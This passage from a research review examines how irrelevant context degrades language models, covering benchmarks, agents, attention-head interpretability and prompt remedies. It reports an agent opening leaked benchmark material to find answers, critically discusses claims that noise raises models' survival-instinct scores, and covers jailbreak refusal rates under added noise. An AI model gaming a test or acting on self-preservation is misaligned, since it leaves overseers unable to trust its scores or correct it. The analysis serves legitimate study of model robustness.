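| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 40.5% | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.9% | 62.7 | 40.3 | 35.8% |
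| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.6% | 48.5 | 26.8 | 44.7% |

The ordinary average still supports the paper's conclusion that a high score on clean questions does not guarantee robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on clean questions, but gpt-oss-120b did best with hard negatives. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which adds noise to users' messages and tool outputs, also found no strong correlation between general reasoning ability and robustness. But the three smallest models' scores fell the most in NoisyBench, so ability and robustness are probably related.

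Individual scores need more caution. The paper reports a second set of scores for the smaller models when it tests remedies, and some of the scores without a remedy differ from the first set. On MultihopRAG with hard negatives, Qwen3-30B scores 28.0 in one set and 61.0 in the other. On AIME25 with random documents, Qwen3-4B scores 60.0 in one set and 18.7 in the other. The paper names the same models for both sets and does not explain the differences.

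### Random text and misalignment

Lee and colleagues argue that random text is enough to make a model misaligned, even when there is no harmful intent behind it. They compare this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

The BBQ scores they cite do not support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 93.0 to 33.7, but both drops came from hard negatives, which Gemini wrote to make the questions harder. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

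Other results in the paper support the claim better. Random chat history lowered all seven models' scores on all three alignment tests:

| Model | Self-Awareness | Survival-Instinct | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 to 76.3 | 84.4 to 53.7 | 94.0 to 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0 to 62.5 | 71.7 to 49.1 | 94.0 to 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 to 89.5 | 100.0 to 90.6 | 93.0 to 85.0 |
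| gpt-oss-120b | 87.6 to 67.7 | 84.7 to 56.7 | 93.0 to 88.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 89.5 to 59.2 | 59.8 to 39.7 | 94.0 to 91.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.8 to 49.3 | 60.2 to 46.3 | 82.0 to 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.3 to 55.8 | 76.5 to 57.8 | 73.0 to 54.7 |

Random documents also did serious damage in a few cases, such as gpt-oss-120b's fall from 84.7 to 49.5 on Survival-Instinct.

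A model can score lower on these tests without having acquired worse aims. Most Survival-Instinct questions offer two options, so a model that picked one at random would score about 50% with a single attempt. With random chat history, five of the seven models scored between 46% and 58%. They may have lost track of the question after thousands of tokens of unrelated conversation.

The scoring makes this harder to judge. The paper describes most scores as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and sets k to 8 where the original test doesn't define it. BBQ has three options, so eight random guesses would include the correct one 96% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁸). If DeepSeek-R1-0528's score of 33.7 was calculated with k = 8, the model must have given wrong answers very consistently, but if k was 1, it did about as well as random guessing.

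A separate test suggests that irrelevant text does not always make models less safe. Lee and colleagues added random text to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 49.0% with random documents and 43.1% with random chat, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82.3% to 75.9% with documents and 79.9% with chat. Refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same or decreased, so the models had not become more cautious in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra text makes the signs of a jailbreak easier to detect. It might also just interfere with a carefully worded attack.

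### Earlier conversation

Random chat history was especially harmful when the task was a conversation. On the retail test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8 without distractors, 70.4 with random documents and 40.0 with random chat. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. Perhaps models confuse an old conversation with a customer's request more easily than they confuse an encyclopedia article with one. But chat histories were also the longest distractors, and the two Qwen models did about as badly with random documents as with random chat.

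Performance fell further when Lee and colleagues put the random chat after the question instead of before it, because the models tended to answer the last message in the chat. In a real chat the user's newest message comes last, so NoisyBench's usual order, with the question last, is more realistic.

In real conversations, though, people usually stay on one subject for a while, and the earlier replies that mislead a model are often about the current task. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined this in 150 WildChat conversations, using GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that earlier replies had misled GPT-5.2 in about 14% of turns. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had tried to correct it. In one story, it confused a new location with an old one. The researchers checked some of the flagged turns by hand, but the 14% figure still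 depends mainly on Claude's judgment.

Some earlier replies in a conversation are relevant context. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that removing earlier replies helps when each message stands alone but lowers quality when a message refers back to something. In tool-use tasks that build on earlier steps, performance collapses without those replies.

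### Agents with tools

Lee and colleagues also turned the models into agents that could plan in several steps and use tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean questions but worse with every kind of distractor.

They give three reasons. Agents are set up to rely on what their tools return, so they may treat a distractor as evidence. A mistaken conclusion from one step also becomes part of the context for the next. And a distractor can affect which tool the agent calls and what it searches for, which brings in more irrelevant text. Suppose an agent needs the year a bridge opened and picks up the wrong year from a distractor. It may then search for events in that year, and the results will seem to confirm that the year is correct.

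This account is plausible, but Lee and colleagues didn't test the three causes separately. An agent also takes more steps than a plain model, so it would have more chances to fail even if each step were equally reliable.

In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much less harm in agents, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, that saved web pages outside the prompt, searched them for particular words and read only the parts they selected. When the researchers added 50 to 400 distractor pages to the saved ones, accuracy on SealQA stayed largely stable in all three systems they compared. However, the cost of one system more than doubled because it often listed every saved file before choosing what to read.

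The distractors in NoisyBench were already in the prompt, while these agents could leave most distractors unopened. That probably explains much of the difference, though GPT-5.6 Luna is also newer than any model in NoisyBench. An agent can still be misled by a page it chooses to open, and it is more likely to open a hard negative than a random page.

Accuracy also doesn't show how an agent failed. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents as the quality of retrieved documents declines, notes that an agent may give a wrong answer, express uncertainty, give no answer or run out of tool calls. For most users, a confident wrong answer is worse than the other outcomes.

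### Longer reasoning with distractors

Lee and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy when the prompt contained distractors, as Gema and colleagues had found with simpler problems. Simply comparing long and short responses would be misleading, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

In one analysis, they sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity, and found that models used more tokens and made more mistakes when the distractor was more similar to the question. But the groups contain different questions, and probably different mixes of random text and hard negatives, so these differences may not be due to similarity alone. The extra reasoning is unlikely to be just a result of having more text to read, because responses did not get longer as distractors did.

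A second analysis accounts for question difficulty by comparing shorter and longer responses to the same question, as Gema and colleagues did. On clean questions, longer responses were more accurate on MuSiQue and the TauBench retail test but less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini. With hard negatives, they were less accurate on every test.

The change on MuSiQue and the retail test is good evidence that distractors alter the relationship between reasoning length and accuracy, since the questions were the same with and without them. It is weaker evidence that cutting the reasoning short would help, because the models chose how long to reason and, as in some of Gema and colleagues' tests, errors may have caused the longer reasoning.

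Setting the amount of reasoning in advance avoids this problem. Pham and colleagues did this with OpenAI models on Seal-0, the hardest part of SealQA. At low, medium and high effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%, and o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may amplify misleading search results. But Seal-0 has only 111 questions, so o3 answered 13, 19 and 16 correctly, and o4-mini answered 7, 6 and 5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results give little evidence that more reasoning helped, and even less that it did harm.

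### Questions that bring poor search results

NoisyBench adds its distractors artificially, while SealQA relies on what a search engine returns. Six researchers spent eight months writing questions that sound natural but lead to conflicting or unhelpful search results. Many of the questions require telling similar people or events apart, or combining facts from several pages.

For Seal-0, Pham and colleagues selected only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout failed to answer in 10 to 15 attempts, with and without search, which is why those models score zero on it. Seal-Hard adds other difficult questions, for a total of 254. The table shows accuracy on Seal-Hard. "Pasted" means a program put Google results into the prompt, and "built-in" means the model used ChatGPT's own search.

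| Model | Search | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pasted | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Pasted | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Pasted | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Built-in | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Built-in | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 37.8% | 63.8% |

In one set of the paper's results, search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. Most of the loss came from questions the model could often answer from what it learned in training. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. The model apparently abandoned correct answers after reading poor search results. The size of the loss is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports accuracy of 19.3% without search and 15.4% with it.

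Pham and colleagues also report that unhelpful search results, which don't contain the correct answer, do more harm than conflicting ones, which mix it with wrong answers. Accuracy was lower with unhelpful results, but most models already did worse on those questions without search. Search lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 11.8 points when the results were unhelpful and by 11.1 points when they were conflicting.

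Poor search results are only part of the difficulty. Given just the documents that support the answer, GPT-4.1 still got 48.0% of the questions right and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%. Five researchers who had not written the questions also tried 50 each, with unlimited use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. On the same questions, o3 scored 28.0%.

A further version, LongSeal, puts one useful document among hard negatives. With the useful document first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% to 3.9% as the number of hard negatives rose from 12 to 30, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. The average prompt also grew from about 28,000 to 70,000 tokens, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the hard negatives' content from the effect of their length.

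Scores on SealQA have risen since. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) list Seal-0 scores of 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 51.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 42.3% for GPT-5.2. Their own 9-billion-parameter model, trained for long web searches, reached 50.0%. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro and their own model but copied the other three scores from earlier reports, so the ranking is approximate. On the full set of 254 questions, Kim and colleagues measured 64.6% to 72.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, depending on how it accessed the web.

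Newer models may score higher for reasons other than being harder to distract. They may know more, or search better and so read fewer bad pages. They may also find the answers online, since the questions have been public since 2025. Pang and colleagues looked for such leaks in another search test, BrowseComp. One agent tried to open material related to the test in 11.2% of runs, and blocking that material lowered its overall accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%.

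Search results can also differ in quality without much change in the score. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) tested a GPT-5.4 agent on 100 Seal-Hard questions with three search services. The agent got a similar number of questions right with each service, although the services differed in how well their results supported the answer and how often they contradicted it. Which questions the agent got right also varied by service.

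SealQA is an extreme case because it was built from questions on which search goes wrong. On *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a broad knowledge test, web search raised the scores of all five leading models tested, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

### Newer models and deployed systems

No NoisyBench scores seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from tests of somewhat smaller recent models with very long prompts. *GraphNIAH* (2026) hides the facts of a reasoning problem in long passages of other text. Across five kinds of distractor, including essays, code and Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41% to 50% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72% to 88%. Gemini's scores did not differ significantly between any two kinds after correction for multiple comparisons.

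Length also had no clear effect. As the prompt grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, which could be chance. Different kinds of unrelated text seem to affect these models about equally. But the comparisons don't include a prompt without distractors, so they don't measure how much the unrelated text lowered accuracy in total. Essays and code are also much easier to ignore than a document on the same subject as the question.

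Evidence from systems in actual use is scarcer still. Medicine is an obvious place to look for it, because patient records contain a lot of text that is irrelevant to any particular question. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* describes MedEduChat, which answers patients' questions using their health records. Clinicians who assessed it worried that the records were disorganized, incomplete and sometimes wrong, and one mentioned confusing abbreviations. Their concerns are reasonable, but the study did not measure whether irrelevant entries changed the answers. That would require asking the same questions with the full record and with a version from which a clinician had removed everything irrelevant.

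## What happens inside the model

Comparing prompts and answers shows only that irrelevant text changes a model's answers. To find out how, researchers take models with public weights, measure what each part of the model contributes to an answer, and then alter some parts to see what changes.

### How researchers trace a behaviour

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a logit for every possible next token.

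To trace a distractor's influence, researchers usually start by running the model twice, with and without the distractor. The activations, the numbers inside the network, will differ in many places, but most of these differences may not affect the answer. To find the ones that do, researchers can set an attention head's output to zero and check whether the distractor still has an effect. They can also copy an activation from the run without the distractor into the run with it, which is called activation patching. If the answer recovers, the distractor's influence must have passed through that point.

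*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) patched activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet replacing the activation at one position was enough to restore or remove the model's citation of the document. The activations at that position must therefore have differed according to the document's relevance.

These methods can't show that a part of the model has only one function. Other parts may also compensate when a researcher switches one off, as Zheng and Shi (2026) point out in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*.

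### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a short context before a factual question and measured how the logits changed. Tokens from the context became more probable, even when the context was a single random word such as "Promotion". The researchers call this contextual entrainment and found it in all five models they tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters.

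Without the context, the distracting token's probability was typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The context could raise that probability by a factor of 10 to 100, but the token usually remained an unlikely answer.

Entrainment resembles an already known behaviour called induction. In induction, if a text contains A followed by B, the model tends to predict B when A appears again. Entrainment makes B more likely even if A doesn't reappear.

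False statements in the context had a stronger effect than true ones, although they didn't answer the question. One such statement, "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", came before a question about Nigeria's capital. True statements on a related subject sometimes helped by making the question clearer. Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but adding a sentence that said Russian is the main language of Russia shifted them to Spanish.

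### Finding the heads responsible

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues instead gave each head an on/off switch and adjusted the switches by gradient descent, the method used to train the model. They optimized for a larger gap between the logits of the correct and distracting tokens, with a penalty that grew with the number of heads switched off.

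For questions about capital cities, it selected 36 heads. The table shows the average logits on test questions that the search had not used.

| Heads | Context | Correct token | Distracting token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | None | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 |
| All on | Distractor | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 |
| 36 off | None | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 |
| 36 off | Distractor | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 |

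The context raised the distracting token's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. The correct token still gained from the context, so these heads seem responsible for the copying but not for the benefit of a related statement.

The correct token had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so entrainment caused almost no wrong answers on this test. The experiment therefore shows that these heads promote the distractor, but it doesn't measure how many real mistakes they cause.

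Switching off the heads had little effect on most other tasks, with losses of up to 3 percentage points in spelling correction and translation. One exception was questions about which continent a landmark is on. The correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens for 97% of these questions before the heads were switched off and 83% afterwards. The published table may contain an error, since the top-three and top-ten accuracies with the heads off are identical for all 15 types of factual question.

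Searches on other types of question selected between 30 and 110 heads. The sets differed, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital or between a fruit and its colour.

Zheng and Shi found that much of the set is shared across relations. They searched for heads on each of 19 relations and on a mixture of them, keeping the top 80 each time. On average, 33 of the heads found for a single relation were also in the mixed set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Switching off the mixed set worked slightly better than switching off the relation's own set, and it hurt performance less on questions without a distractor. But heads found on one relation also worked better on similar relations than on different ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that relations share a core of heads but also use others that depend on the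 relation.

In Zheng and Shi's tests, switching off the shared heads widened the gap between the correct and distracting tokens by 1.46 times as much as the distractor had narrowed it. The table above shows a similar overshoot, with a final gap of 13.20 compared with 10.76 in the original model without a distractor. Such overshoot is expected because both searches rewarded the largest possible gap instead of restoring the gap to its original size. Zheng and Shi also left out about a quarter of their test prompts, mainly because the distractor had too little effect.

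### Whole sentences and opinions

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the work to whole sentences in 26 models. When a prompt contains "Paris is part of France" and the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", a model becomes more likely to reply with the Paris sentence. In the six models that Liu and Chu searched for attention heads, the context multiplied the probability of each token in the repeated sentence by about 7.5 on average.

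The same six models also answered the questions freely. Three were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the other three were versions of them that their developers trained to follow instructions. A true statement about something else lowered accuracy by about 32 points on average for the base models, but by only about 4 for the instruction-tuned versions. The rest of the research in this section mostly uses base models, so it may exaggerate the problem for chat models.

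Liu and Chu also used questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The context was a statement about one issue, such as wanting neighbours who share one's language, and the question was about another, such as the importance of family. The researchers checked whether the model's answer stayed on the same side as its answer without context.

| Model's answer without context | Same side after a supporting statement | Same side after an opposing statement |
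|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 82.1% | 73.4% |
| Opposing | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Models were 8.7 points more likely to keep their original position when the context supported it. But they often changed sides even then, so the opinion in the context had little to do with much of the change. The researchers classified each answer by comparing its embedding with those of a supporting and an opposing statement. This method may not reliably distinguish between texts that use similar words to say opposite things.

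To reduce entrainment, Liu and Chu searched for heads on 16 relations and switched off those selected in at least half of the searches, which made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Entrainment then raised each token's probability about 3 times, down from about 7.5 times. Before the heads were switched off, average accuracy was 77.5% without a distracting statement and 60.7% with one. Switching them off raised the second figure to 64.5%, so halving entrainment (on the logarithmic scale they used) recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy.

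Switching off the heads found separately for each relation removed almost all entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1%. These larger changes also damaged the models, lowering accuracy without context by 6.8 points. Even so, the results suggest that copying is only part of the reason irrelevant context leads to wrong answers.

### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

Entrainment can lower the probability of "Berlin" by raising the logits of other tokens, but it does not explain why the logit of "Berlin" itself would fall. Kukreja and colleagues tried to explain this in their study of the Intrusion Pathway. The table shows how each context in their running example changed the logit of "Berlin" as the continuation of "The capital of Germany is".

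| Class | Context | Change in logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

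If another token's logit stays the same, lowering the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1 cuts its probability relative to that token to about a third, while raising it by 1.8 multiplies that ratio by about six.

The average effects over many factual questions were less consistent. Short irrelevant sentences lowered the correct token's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

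A lower logit doesn't always mean a lower probability, because the logits of other tokens may fall too. In Llama 3.1 8B, short sentences lowered the correct token's logit by 1.45, but its lead over the highest-scoring other token shrank by only 0.28. Paragraphs of about 100 tokens lowered the logit by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20.

Kukreja and colleagues followed the irrelevant text through the model in several steps.

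**Enrichment.** MLPs add associated information at a word's position. They do this for "Germany" and also for "Computers", which is irrelevant to the question. The irrelevant sentence left the measured information about Germany almost unchanged, so the model had not lost its information about the country.

Some attention heads copy the irrelevant words to the final position, where the model predicts the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the information at one word's position with another word's while keeping the heads' attention fixed, and the heads' output shifted toward the new word. But blocking these heads from reading the irrelevant text changed the correct token's logit by at most about 0.1, so this copying can't explain much of the damage.

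**Selective reading.** Other attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, attend more to text that fits the question, such as a city in a sentence about capitals. About 1% of their attention went to unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% to a correct answer in a matching sentence.

**Changes in the middle layers.** Those heads mostly attended little to the irrelevant text, but the middle layers as a whole still behaved differently. In four of the five models, replacing these layers' attention outputs at the final position with those from a clean run restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. The same replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful context. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did not restore the logit lost when paragraphs were longer.

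**Intrusion heads.** The researchers then looked for attention heads that attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the correct answer when that text was present. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads, and most were in the last third of the layers. When the prompt includes "Computers are useful", these heads add more support for "Computers" and less for "Berlin".

When Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output by source, they found that support for "Berlin" fell because the contributions from the question itself weakened. The part from the irrelevant sentence promoted the distractor but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer.

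It is less clear that irrelevance causes this loss. Much of the loss disappeared when the baseline prompt began with neutral filler of the same length instead of having no added text, so part of it may result from having any text before the question. The increase in support for the distractor remained with this baseline.

The study reports that none of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 8B were among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues had found for capital cities. The two sets are therefore different, but two unrelated sets of these sizes would have no heads in common about half the time, so the result isn't evidence that they are unusually separate.

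### Masking the intrusion heads

To reduce the damage, Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of all heads, excluding any that scored highly at finding answers in helpful context. They then prevented the selected heads from attending to the context from the final position.

Masking a head's attention to the context also increases the question's contribution to the head's output. A head's attention always adds up to 100%, so if 20% had gone to the context, masking redistributes that share and multiplies the other contributions by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

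The researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions, then tested the same heads on four other tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC are the arithmetic tests described earlier, HotpotQA combines facts from several articles, and PubMedQA asks about medical abstracts. Distractors lowered accuracy, and the table shows how much of that loss each method recovered, averaged over the models tested.

| Method | GSM-DC | GSM-IC | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | Average |
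|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 heads masked | 57.3% | 58.5% | 48.5% | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| 20 heads masked | 28.8% | 27.8% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 30.5% |
| Clean activation | 96.7% | 108.8% | 85.5% | 99.3% | 97.6% |

Masking 20 heads recovered less because that set included some of the heads that use helpful context. The PubMedQA figure for masking ten heads is uncertain, because the study's comparison of all three methods under the same conditions gave 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

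The averages also hide large differences between conditions. With eight extra paragraphs on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. With four extra paragraphs, masking left Llama's accuracy at 44% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 50% to 46%. Most HotpotQA scores are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 questions per condition, so individual results could easily be off by several points.

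The 97.6% recovery is weak evidence about where the damage began. To get it, the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the final position with its counterpart from a run without the distractor, and did this for every token the model produced. In Llama, they made the replacement just before the last two of 32 layers, by which point the model had mostly chosen the next token. This comes close to supplying the answer from the run without the distractor.

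The method also requires a clean version of the prompt, which could be given to the model directly instead. Kukreja and colleagues present it as a diagnostic test, not a practical remedy. They also tried it on larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy on the first answer token in GSM-IC rose from 40.8% with a distractor to 65.6%, compared with 57.8% on the original problems. They do not report masking heads in models of that size.

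The masking results are more useful in practice but harder to explain. In Llama, irrelevant context lowered the correct token's logit on factual questions by 1.45 to 1.88, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.01 to 0.02. It is unclear how such a small change could recover more than half of the lost accuracy on longer tasks. Small improvements may accumulate as the model writes an answer, or masking may help in ways largely unrelated to the mechanism found on factual questions.

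Masking intrusion heads can also reduce the benefit of helpful context. Masking 14 to 17 of these heads per model lowered the correct token's logit after a golden passage by 0.03 to 0.23. The passage had raised that logit by about 0.5 to 1.0, so most of the benefit remained, but Qwen2.5-7B lost roughly a quarter of it.

The drawback of masking may matter more when a prompt contains both relevant and irrelevant context, as search results often do. In a test with one irrelevant and one golden passage, masking 20 intrusion heads across both passages lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The mask doesn't distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones. But masking ten heads improved average accuracy on HotpotQA and PubMedQA, which also mix useful and useless passages, so the benefit can outweigh the drawback.

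Nearly all the head-level results in this study come from open base models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the rest come from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts used to identify the heads contained an irrelevant sentence of about 12 tokens or a paragraph of about 100. The correct token's logit stopped falling once the irrelevant context reached about 50 tokens, but the longest context in that comparison was 300. An agent's prompt can be hundreds of times longer, and its distractors are often much more closely related to the subject of the question.

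### How copying and relevance can coexist

Models can favour any token that has appeared in the prompt and also respond strongly to relevance, because many attention heads add to the same residual stream.

Suppose copying adds 2 to the logit of every word in the context, and heads that select suitable answers add another 5 to a word that fits the question. After "Computers are useful", the logit of "Computers" rises by 2, far too little to overtake "Berlin". After "The capital of Germany is Munich", the logit of "Munich" rises by 7 because the word also fits the question, and the model may give the wrong answer.

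The same reasoning could apply when two relevant passages conflict. Copying would raise the logits of both answers by a similar amount, so the choice would depend mostly on other properties of the passages, such as how directly each one addresses the question.

These numbers are invented. Real heads affect one another, but adding up their effects is a reasonable approximation. When Zheng and Shi switched off different combinations of shared and relation-specific heads, a formula that added the effects explained 57% of the variation in the results. Allowing for interactions raised this only to 58%.

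Copying and sensitivity to meaning also change differently as models grow. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment in Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Putting a false answer in the context raised its logit by 9.7 in the smallest model but by 2.3 in the largest. For a random word, the increase grew from 0.8 in the smallest model to 2.0 in the largest. Pythia models showed a similar pattern.

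The researchers suggest that larger models get better both at copying and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word contains no claim to reject, so only the stronger copying affects it. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't examine the models' components. Both families date from 2023, and even in the largest Cerebras-GPT model the false answer gained slightly more than the random word. The trends may not continue in much larger models.

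Irrelevant context can also influence an answer when the model doesn't copy words from it. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B the statement "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" and asked for the original language of a work called *A Secret*. The model answered "Japanese" instead of "French". "Japanese" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model seems to have combined Honda's link to Japan with the type of answer requested, a language.

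Unrelated statements lowered the model's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but they changed 38.3% of its answers. When the researchers converted the residual stream into words at each layer, the general category, "languages", appeared at earlier layers than any particular language.

Cheng and colleagues traced the influence of the context by adding noise to the words in either the context or the question and then restoring activations one at a time. Information from the question began to reach later positions around layer 8, and information from the context reached the final position from layer 17. Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave, but their strength differed.

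The researchers then took 1,000 cases in which the context had determined the answer and, at just two layers, blocked the final position from attending to the context. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question, though not necessarily a correct one. This shows that the context was still competing with the question late in the calculation.

### Completeness and sufficiency

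No study appears to have traced a preference for semantically complete passages to particular components of a model. The closest work, *Knowing When to Stop* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), concerns sufficiency, meaning whether a model has read enough to answer a question. The researchers gave models a document in growing portions, recorded the outputs of the models' attention heads, and trained small classifiers to predict sufficiency from those outputs.

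The classifiers achieved F1 scores of 87 to 91 out of 100 in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Asking the model whether it had enough information gave a score of 53 for the smallest model and 83 for the largest. The smallest model's activations therefore contained some information about sufficiency that the model could not report reliably.

Part of the classifiers' success may come from detecting how much text the model has read, since a longer portion is more likely to contain the answer. If the documents were equally long and the answers evenly spread through them, a classifier that used only that length could score about 78. The study also didn't alter the heads to see whether the models' answers changed, so it doesn't show that models use this information when answering.

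Researchers could also use the experiment suggested earlier, with a complete and an incomplete version of the Tarnmouth passage, to study how completeness affects a model's internal processing. If the model followed the complete version more often, they could transfer activations between the two runs and look for the parts that changed its choice.

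## Prompts, training and filtering that reduce distraction

Remedies for distraction also help show what causes it. If a model improves immediately when told to ignore irrelevant text, it could already recognize much of that text and needed only the instruction to disregard it. If it improves only after training, the cause is more likely what it learned before.

### Instructions, examples and votes

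Shi and colleagues tried several simple remedies on GSM-IC. They added the instruction mentioned earlier, which permitted the model to ignore irrelevant information. They also changed the one solved problem in their usual prompt, which asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have together. They added the sentence "Liz has 4 peaches" and left the solution unchanged, to show the model how to ignore a distractor. Finally, they tried self-consistency, which means sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer. The table shows the results for code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting.

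| Method | Variants solved | Problems with every variant solved |
|---|---|---|
| One solved example | 72.4% | 6 of 100 |
| Instruction added | 77.8% | 15 of 100 |
| Distractor in the example | 76.8% | 14 of 100 |
| Instruction and distractor | 78.1% | 17 of 100 |
| Majority vote over 20 answers | 88.1% | 30 of 100 |

The instruction and the altered example helped by similar amounts, and combining them added almost nothing. They probably work in the same way, by making the model less likely to treat every detail as relevant. Neither lowered accuracy much on ordinary GSM8K problems, where it was 60.3% with the usual prompt, 58.8% with the instruction and 59.3% with the altered example.

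Using four ordinary solved examples instead of one raised accuracy on GSM8K to 66.3% but lowered it on GSM-IC problems that take more than two steps. On those problems, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.4% without the instruction and from 76.0% to 70.6% with it. Examples in which every number matters may make a model more likely to use every number, although the four examples also had longer solutions than the single one.

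The vote helped most. It raised accuracy on the original problems only from 95.0% to 96.0%, but it cut the loss caused by distractors from 22.6 points to 7.9. A vote can correct an error only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Most of the errors that distractors caused in GSM-IC were therefore on problems the model usually solved but could get wrong in a single attempt. On the remaining variants a wrong answer still won the vote, so the model still solved every variant of only 30 problems.

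Shi and colleagues also report that at least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the variants. This is weak evidence that the model solves the variants reliably, because a model that solved each problem only a quarter of the time would also have a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

### Prompting with longer contexts

Prompting did much less for the reasoning models in NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues used a prompt format designed to help models find and reason over material in a large collection of documents. They tested three models with three kinds of distractor. With this format, the average score fell in four of the nine cases, by up to 27%, and rose by less than 4% in another four.

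The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives. Its reported average more than doubled, from 6.3 to 14.4. The harmonic mean exaggerates this gain too, because the score on one tool-use test rose from 0.8 to 3.5. The ordinary average rose from 26.8 to 33.2, mostly because of two alignment tests.

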